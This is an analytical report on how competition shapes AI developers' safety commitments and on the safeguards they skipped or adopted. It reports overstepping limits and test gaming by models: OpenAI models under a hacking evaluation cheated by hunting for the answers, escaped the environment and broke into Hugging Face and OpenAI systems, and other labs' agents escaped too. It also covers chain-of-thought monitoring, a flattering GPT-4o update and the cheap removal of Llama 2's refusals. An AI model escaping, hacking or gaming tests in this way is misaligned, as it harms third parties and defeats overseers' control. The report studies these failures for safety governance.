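The institute hopes that publishing grades will create reputational pressure to offset competitive pressure. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and pointed out that more than half of them now answer it. But answering a survey takes little effort, and xAI, whose score fell by almost half, didn't answer this time.

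### How safety frameworks changed

Anthropic's safety framework of 2023 was the first, and by October 2025 thirteen organisations had one. The frameworks have also become longer and cover more dangers. Google DeepMind's now includes manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company. But the institute's reviewers complained that the thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company has crossed one. They also found it often unclear who can enforce a framework. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and it isn't clear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

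The most disputed change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

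Anthropic had another reason, which had less to do with competitors. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. GovAI explains that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it. A strict promise can therefore make a company's own risk assessments less trustworthy, especially if nobody else checks them.

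Anthropic used to promise a high level of protection for future safeguards and reserve the right to lower it if rivals did less. Under the new policy, it starts with a lower level and may add more. The policy also turned some commitments into recommendations to the industry, including security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic didn't remove any safeguards it was already using.

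In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not firm commitments. By April 2026, it had met two of these goals, neither of which required it to hold back a model. It had started some ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how keeping different data could improve its safeguards.

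Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, partly because a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor didn't have equivalent ones. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit that a pause was unlikely than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't fulfil.

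They also saw a drawback in dropping the promise. Breaking a public commitment to pause would have drawn criticism and perhaps attention from regulators, whereas a company that reports a high risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway will draw less. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but every company has that freedom.

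### Matching a rival's weaker safeguards

Anthropic's footnote was not unusual. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared the risk from the companies' own models with the risk from models or tools that others had already released. Such a comparison could let a company lower its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

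The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use a rival's model instead. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. To use it, the company must confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, and conclude that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain better protected than the rival. Meta's framework uses the comparison to define danger, so a model reaches its "critical" threshold only if a particular catastrophe wouldn't happen without that model.

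Anthropic broadened its version of this clause in October 2024. The 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and required Anthropic to consult the government. The new version applied whenever another developer reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

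Williams and colleagues accept the basic reasoning but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to know how capable its rival's model is, and developers struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models. It would also have to know what safeguards the rival uses, some of which are secret. Commercial pressure could lead the company to overestimate the rival's model and underestimate its safeguards.

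Even with perfect information, the total risk can rise if a careful company copies a careless one. Accidents are the clearest example. Suppose that a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year, and one with strong safeguards harms one in ten million. If the careless company has 10 million users and the careful one has 100 million, each harms about 10 people a year, for a total of 20. If the careful company then adopts the weak safeguards, it harms about 100 of its own users a year and the total rises to 110, since its rival's poor record does nothing to protect them.

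The same is true of the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2% with two independent models and almost 6% with six. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

The argument for lowering safeguards is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a determined criminal can choose the least protected model. But the criminal may not know which model that is, or may find it hard to use. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone.

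Small increases in risk can also compound. If six companies in turn each accept a 5% rise in total risk, the total ends up 34% higher, though each could truthfully say it had added very little. A single careless company could also lead all the others to lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's limits the damage only slightly, since a company can meet it by being barely better than the worst.

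Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. Courts might not accept this reasoning either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. An AI company that identified a risk and then weakened its safeguards would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

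They give no example of a company lowering a safeguard under one of these clauses. But the clauses formalise a habit that Domingos and Han saw in their experiment, where players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after a rival had done so.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The Accord followed a series of incidents in which models had broken out of test environments, and in some cases into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up for frontier models:

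1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

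On paper, the Accord answers some of the reviewers' complaints about safety frameworks, because it gives particular people the job of checking and following up. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the Accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company that ignores it faces no new penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The Accord mentions that laws might follow.

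The carmakers' emergency-braking pledge had a numerical target, a deadline and a defined test. Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions the Accord having any of these. Without them, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced arrangements for outside assessors to work inside the companies. These fit the third layer, but the companies might have made them without the Accord.

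### Promises that became law

California, New York and the European Union now require some of what AI companies once promised voluntarily, including publishing safety frameworks. California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with its AI Act, provides for safety and security reports, and GovAI thinks these contain broadly the same information as Anthropic's new risk reports. In its index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But all of them except xAI also weakened their promises to pause, and Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, still had no framework in June 2026. The index therefore provides some evidence that the laws changed what companies write, but little that they led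 companies to use more safeguards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had contributions from more than 100 independent experts, notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 but that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary.

### What experts expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

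One of the 24 risks was competition, meaning a race between developers or countries that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It was among the five risks that the experts expected to do the most harm. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at about 7% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

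That is a larger proportional drop than for dangerous AI capabilities, where the chance fell from 21.5% to about 12%. The experts may think a race is easier to restrain than a dangerous technology. But the question combined what companies might do voluntarily with what governments might make them do, so the answers don't show how much of the improvement depends on rules.

For most AI risks, the experts also rated users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and developers as somewhat less so. This matches the dependence claim's premise that much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

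Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers isn't enough, because a company that slows down bears the disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit. They didn't ask the experts whether voluntary action would be enough, so this is their own interpretation. The panel also isn't independent of the arguments in the earlier sections, because Casper, Han and Trout are among the paper's many authors, a large number of whom took part as experts.

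The percentages are probably less reliable than the ranking. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% completed the survey, and those most worried about AI may have been the most willing to answer. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. In earlier research, specialists often gave much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records did.

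## Safety measures that AI developers left unused or delayed

Grades cover whole companies, so they don't show why a company left out a particular safeguard. Enough is public about a few such decisions to examine them individually: a hidden mark in AI-written text, a promise of computing power for alignment research, the publication of safety tests, and the monitoring of models during testing. In each case it matters whether the measure worked, whether the company knew it worked, what the company would have given up to use it, what reason the company gave, and what happened later.

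### A hidden mark in ChatGPT's text

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several plausible ones. A text watermark uses a secret key to make some of those choices slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce.

Suppose a watermark's key marks half of all words as favoured, and the model picks favoured words 60% of the time. A 1,000-word essay from the model will contain about 600 of them, while a human writer would use about 500, give or take 16, so the watermark is unmistakable. A 100-word email is harder to judge, because the model would use about 60 favoured words and roughly one human email in 35 would contain at least that many by chance.

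OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had argued about it for about two years and could have released it about a year earlier. In OpenAI's own tests, the watermark identified long enough passages from ChatGPT 99.9% of the time and didn't make the writing worse. OpenAI therefore knew that it worked, at least on text copied unchanged.

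Watermarking would likely have lost OpenAI customers. In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival didn't. In another survey that OpenAI commissioned, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. Such a tool would mostly benefit teachers and readers, while the people it caught would be users. The wording of the first survey matches the two-developer game, in which a careful company loses business only because its rival is less careful.

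OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said that anyone could remove the watermark by running the text through a translator or another language model. It also said that readers might look down on non-native English speakers for using ChatGPT as a writing aid.

A careful propagandist could easily remove the watermark, but many students wouldn't bother. OpenAI was already labeling its AI-generated images, even though it acknowledged that people could easily remove those labels too, so doubt about whether the watermark works can't fully explain why OpenAI treated text differently. The worry about second-language writers doesn't apply to images, so it could explain the difference, but the survey could explain it equally well.

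Google did add a text watermark, SynthID, to its Gemini chatbot in 2024, after a trial on about 20 million responses in which users rated marked and unmarked text almost identically. The trial couldn't measure users' fear of getting caught, because they didn't know which responses were marked. Google also opened its detection service only to a limited group of testers at first, so a student using Gemini was unlikely to be caught by a teacher this way. Gemini's audience kept growing. Evidently a large developer can add a watermark that few people can detect and still gain users, but such a watermark was never OpenAI's main worry.

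The EU's AI Act could remove the competitive disadvantage of watermarking, because it requires all providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a way that software can detect. The requirement was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. It is too soon to tell whether the law has changed OpenAI's practice. The law doesn't prescribe a watermark, and it requires robust methods only as far as they are technically feasible, so OpenAI could still argue that text watermarks are too easy to remove. If OpenAI starts to watermark text once its rivals have to do the same, fear of losing users was probably a large part of why it didn't do so earlier.

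### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The following May, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received that share, according to people familiar with its work.

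Nobody can say what the computing power would have achieved, because the research it was meant for didn't happen. But OpenAI itself chose the amount, and presumably thought the problem needed about that much.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same month. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which supports part of what the anonymous sources told Kahn, although he gave no figure. Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

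The tradeoff in keeping the promise is clearer than in most such cases because OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. Chips used by the alignment researchers couldn't also serve paying customers or train the next model. In November 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT for several weeks because it couldn't serve them all.

OpenAI had originally pledged the 20% of computing power to the problem of controlling superhuman AI. In the summer of 2024, after American senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI said the 20% was for safety work across the whole company. That promise is much easier to keep, because the company can count content filters and routine product testing as safety work.

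The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which would become a smaller share as the company's supply grew. If that supply doubled every year, the pledged amount would be only 2.5% of it after three years. Unlike the carmakers' braking pledge, this one came with no public figures on progress, so outsiders had to rely on leaks to learn whether OpenAI had kept its word.

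### Safety tests published late

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with each major model, describing how they tested it for dangers and what they found. Outsiders can then notice a missing test or a worrying result. Although the card doesn't make the model safer by itself, a company that expects outsiders to look has a reason to test properly.

Several well-known models came out before their documents did:

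| Model | Released | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o (OpenAI)** | May 2024 | About 12 weeks later |
| **R1 (DeepSeek)** | January 2025 | Safety tests about eight months later |
| **Deep research (OpenAI)** | February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google)** | March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| **GPT-4.1 (OpenAI)** | April 2025 | No system card |
| **Grok 4 (xAI)** | July 2025 | About six weeks later |

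Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental, although anyone could already use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Each explanation depends on a definition that the company controls.

If a developer replaces its model after six months, a document published six weeks late is missing for almost a quarter of the time the model is in use. The first weeks are also when outsiders know least about what the model can do.

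Writing up finished tests costs very little compared with training a model, so a long delay in publishing the results suggests that the company either hadn't finished testing at launch or gave publication a low priority. The launch of GPT-4o provides some evidence of hurried testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a Washington Post investigation, which found that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date that leaders had already set, and one of them told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began.

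OpenAI disputed this. Its spokesman said that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company hadn't cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. Both accounts could be accurate if the team ran every planned test but had too little time to think about the results. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so it had a commercial reason to keep to the date.

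Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, but the developers write these reports themselves. An early dispute under the law was about what a company had promised, not whether it had published a report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without the extra protection against misalignment that its safety framework required at that risk level. OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was ambiguous.

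### Tests without monitors

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. They were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers elsewhere. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's own research systems. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI. A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

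OpenAI already had a safeguard that might have stopped its models from breaking into Hugging Face during tests. In chain-of-thought monitoring, software checks the reasoning a model writes out before it acts and alerts staff to signs of harmful intentions. OpenAI used it on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

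That estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI made them better at recognising this kind of behaviour while it was investigating the attack. It also assumes that somebody would have acted on the alarm. In late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed a model reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a different security tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity. Staff traced it to one of the hacking tests, but those on call decided that the test could continue. After a second alarm in early July, OpenAI shut down the affected system, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The activity that led to the attack began the next day. OpenAI noticed it on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

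OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of its other safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would stop the company from finding out how well a model can hack, which it needs to know before deciding how to protect the released version. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts staff. In its technical report, OpenAI explains only that its monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents and not on research. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites one employee who said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

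The technical report also describes guardrails from OpenAI's released products that were missing from the tests. One uses a second model to review risky actions before they are carried out. OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI also repeated the hacking test with the instructions and supporting software that its customers' models use. In early experiments, this could cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test to less than a hundredth of its usual level.

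### The warnings and the cost of listening

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives in emails that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

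The Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the warning reached executives. Only the employees' accounts support the claim that nothing changed afterwards. The employees were worried about keeping the models secure and judging how advanced the models were, and they don't seem to have predicted an attack like the one in July.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report. Pusateri added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety work faster. (Whether employees who give such warnings can change anything is a question of its own.)

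OpenAI hasn't said what it would have cost to monitor the tests. If monitoring had slowed all of the company's research by 1%, or about four days a year, a month-long halt to research would cause as much delay as eight years of monitoring. The actual disruption was at least comparable to such a halt. OpenAI paused an important stage of training on the models it was preparing for release, and five weeks after disclosing the attack, it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. It described the cost and delay as significant.

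With these numbers, monitoring the tests would have been worthwhile for OpenAI even if it cared nothing about Hugging Face, as long as it expected to prevent one such halt every eight years. This case is very different from the watermark, because harm to others doesn't explain why OpenAI left the monitors off when its own losses would have justified turning them on. Its executives may have thought an attack much less likely than it was, or given the next release date more weight than a risk they couldn't measure.

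### What changed after the attack

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in a test or in the kind of training the company had paused. The most serious alarms go to staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27 more directly than a better monitor would, because staff no longer need proof of danger before they stop a test.

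OpenAI has also isolated its test systems more strictly and is training its models to stop when a task is impossible. This training matters because the hacking test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and most of the forbidden communication between models during the attack was about those 198. In September, the company disclosed further incidents and said it didn't think the industry could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

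No law required any of the missing safeguards. Booth found that no law governed the security of models a company runs only internally. OpenAI didn't have to disclose the attack either. California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the New York law would have covered this attack, according to Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored it, but lobbying by OpenAI and others led to the higher threshold.

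When California approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments that included an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. The attack happened anyway, so a legal duty to have a review committee evidently doesn't ensure that a developer turns on a monitor.

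Within weeks, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding answers from the company, and Alabama sent it a subpoena on August 24.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight, and he blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI responded that it has improved safety since the summer, according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. According to Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and alleges that the company's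 experimental agents escaped their test environments more than 80 times.

No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If one does, the employees' emails could matter a great deal, because a company that received a specific warning will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to monitor their tests, even if no law mentions monitoring.

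Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers internal tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Act may not give the Commission power over these incidents.

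### Competition, doubt and disorganisation

Competition is an obvious possible cause in all these cases, and there is direct evidence for it in two of them. OpenAI asked its users what they would do if a rival didn't watermark its text, and its executives responded to a warning about monitoring by citing release dates. But a release date can matter for other reasons, such as a promise to customers or investors. Companies also miss deadlines and overlook warnings in industries where companies aren't competing to release products first.

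Doubt about whether a measure works explains the watermark case fairly well, since the weakness OpenAI pointed to was real. It doesn't explain the monitoring case, because OpenAI trusted the same monitors enough to run them on most of its employees' coding work.

Disorganisation explains more of what happened before the attack. One team saw models reaching the internet in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July alarm didn't understand how serious the problem was. OpenAI also seems to have had long-standing security problems. Some employees raised concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Outside researchers told the Times that they had recently found ways to read employees' internal messages, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

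Disorganisation and competition are hard to separate, because a company in a hurry has less time to get organised. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of an AI security company, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown so fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about protecting its systems. But a gap caused by disorganisation should stay closed once the company has noticed it and put someone in charge, while one caused by competition should reopen when a launch is near. The real test of OpenAI's 30-minute rule will therefore come when an alarm threatens to delay an important release.

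Google, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, so OpenAI's own habits can't be the full explanation. The companies may all have mistakenly believed that a closed test environment was enough protection. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that such environments are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their systems from the internet, but OpenAI's models could still reach a service for downloading software. An OpenAI employee also told Booth that models had broken out before and that the company tried to patch each hole. Staff at OpenAI therefore already knew of the danger, though they may have thought of it as a series of small faults.

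The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If developers doubt the measure, better evidence and cheaper tools can overcome that doubt. If a company is disorganised, it needs clear responsibility and outside checks, which it can arrange without a law if its leaders want them. If competition is the cause, even well-informed and well-organised companies will leave the measure out until their rivals have to use it too.

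### How common such omissions are

Hand-picked cases can't show how often AI developers use safety techniques that nothing requires. Suppose two developers each consider 500 safety measures in a year, and one skips five while the other skips 250. If reporters learn of four omissions at each company, the two will look equally careless.

Accidents and leaks also determine which omissions become public. If OpenAI's models had behaved well in July, people outside the company would probably still not know about the missing monitors or the employees' emails. Other developers may have similar gaps that haven't yet led to an accident. On the other hand, a search for omissions misses the times when somebody asked for an extra week of testing and got it, because those rarely make the news.

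OpenAI appears in all of these cases, but this is weak evidence that it is less careful than its rivals. It has the best-known product, so more reporters follow it, and many of its former employees have spoken publicly. It also published an unusually detailed account of its own failure, which gave critics much more evidence than they would otherwise have had.

A count of incidents doesn't show how often a safety measure fails unless the number of tests is also known. If California is right that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments more than 80 times, those escapes could have happened in 1,000 tests or in ten million. The environments would have failed often in the first case and almost never in the second, although a single escape can still do serious damage.

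Late documentation is the easiest of these omissions to count, because the release dates of models and documents are both public. Someone could list every frontier model released in a year and record how long its documentation took to appear. The table above can't be used to calculate the proportion that were late, because it lists only late ones. Internal safeguards are much harder to count, since outsiders don't know how many tests a company runs or which ones it monitors. An assessor with access to a company's records could choose 100 tests at random and check how many had a working monitor, without waiting for one to go wrong.

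## Safety measures that AI developers adopted without being required to

AI developers have also adopted safety measures that no law required, and some of these took time or computing power, or reduced sales. Any measure that did so could refute the strong version of the dependence claim, provided the developer wasn't responding to outside pressure. The timing of a measure and what rivals did afterwards give some clues about the motive.

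### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback has spread further than any other technique from alignment research. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Christiano and Leike used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human comparisons. The team wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula, and regarded the method as a step towards safe AI.

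The extra training that turned GPT-3 into the largest version of InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. It made the model worse at some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained this way, in November 2022. Anthropic's Claude followed in March 2023, Meta's Llama 2 in July and Alibaba's Qwen in September. By January 2024 DeepSeek was using a simpler version of the method, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In little more than a year, the technique had spread to Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all scored poorly in the AI Safety Index. Developers had an obvious reason to use it, since a chatbot without it is awkward to talk to.

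But developers who adopt a technique to please customers will also tune it for that purpose. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Safety training is also easy to undo when a company publishes its model's weights. In 2023, researchers with a budget of less than $200 retrained Llama 2 so that it hardly ever refused a harmful request.

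### Filters for dangerous requests

Filters that block help with weapons do very little for customers, who seldom want such help and may have harmless chemistry questions blocked. These filters are therefore a better test of what developers will do for other people's safety.

Anthropic builds its constitutional classifiers by writing a list of what to allow and forbid, having a model produce many example conversations from the list, and training filters on them. In the original version, one filter checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. In January 2025 Anthropic reported a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

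A year later Anthropic described a cheaper version. A very small filter reads the model's internal activity as it works, which costs almost nothing because the model has already done that computation. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger filter, which reads the request and the answer together. The company reported these costs:

| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra computing power** | 23.7% | About 1% |
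| **Harmless requests wrongly refused** | 0.38% | 0.05% |

A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay about $237 million a year for the older filters and about $10 million for the newer ones. The newer filters also block fewer harmless requests, about 500 per million instead of 3,800.

Several of the largest developers were already using filters before January 2026, earlier than would be expected if the alignment tax decides whether developers use a technique. OpenAI started to block requests about biological and chemical weapons with its o3 model in April 2025, Anthropic turned on its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May, and xAI described its own filters for Grok 4 in August. Their filters may have cost less to run than the version Anthropic had published, and may have been weaker. Anthropic acted when it could no longer rule out, from its tests, that the model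 would help a novice make such a weapon. It had said in its safety framework that it would add protection once a model had that ability, so this voluntary promise seems to have worked as intended. OpenAI acted when it judged that o3 was close to giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon but could not yet do so.

The lower cost may still affect how many models and subjects the filters cover, which outsiders can't easily see. It has done less for developers who had no filters. Charbel's complaint that each company's safety team has to rebuild the filters suggests that a smaller company like Mistral lacks engineers more than computing power, so a 95% cut in the computing bill wouldn't help it much.

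The early filters are probably the clearest evidence against the strong version of the dependence claim. They used computing power, annoyed some customers and mainly protected strangers, and companies introduced them well over a year before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But European rules for general-purpose AI were about to take effect, so even here the companies may have been anticipating regulation.

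### Taking hacking out of an open model

A company that publishes its model's weights can't rely on filters, because anyone who runs a copy of the model can leave them out. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the Chinese developer Moonshot instead removed hacking data before it released the weights of its new model.

The cut lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed twice as many tasks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%. The American standards agency NIST measured a similar 32% for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets towards a working attack. Moonshot therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model had gained, and people who download it still get a far more dangerous tool than Kimi K3.

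Moonshot's removal of this material from the training data may also be easy to reverse. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed the material only from that later stage, the base may still contain much of what the company wanted to keep out. Some evidence suggests that removing such material earlier works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left dangerous biology out of small models' training data from the beginning, and the models still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on the kind of text they had missed.

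AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that Moonshot announced the cut as fear of AI-powered hacking grew. Moonshot may also have had a more specific scare. Antipov's *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (2026) reports that the model had learned to break into the Linux operating system without being asked. A company also has a selfish reason to be careful before it publishes a model's weights, since it can't recall them afterward.

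The trimming probably made the model only slightly less capable, since Moonshot says that it still rivals the best American models at programming. Even so, Moonshot was trying to catch up with richer competitors when it made its product slightly worse at something and disclosed by how much. Maier found that account unusually frank for a product launch. It isn't yet clear whether other companies that publish their models' weights will do the same, but the next few Chinese releases should be informative.

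### Holding back a finished model

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own software before attackers had a similar model. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in its ability to find them.

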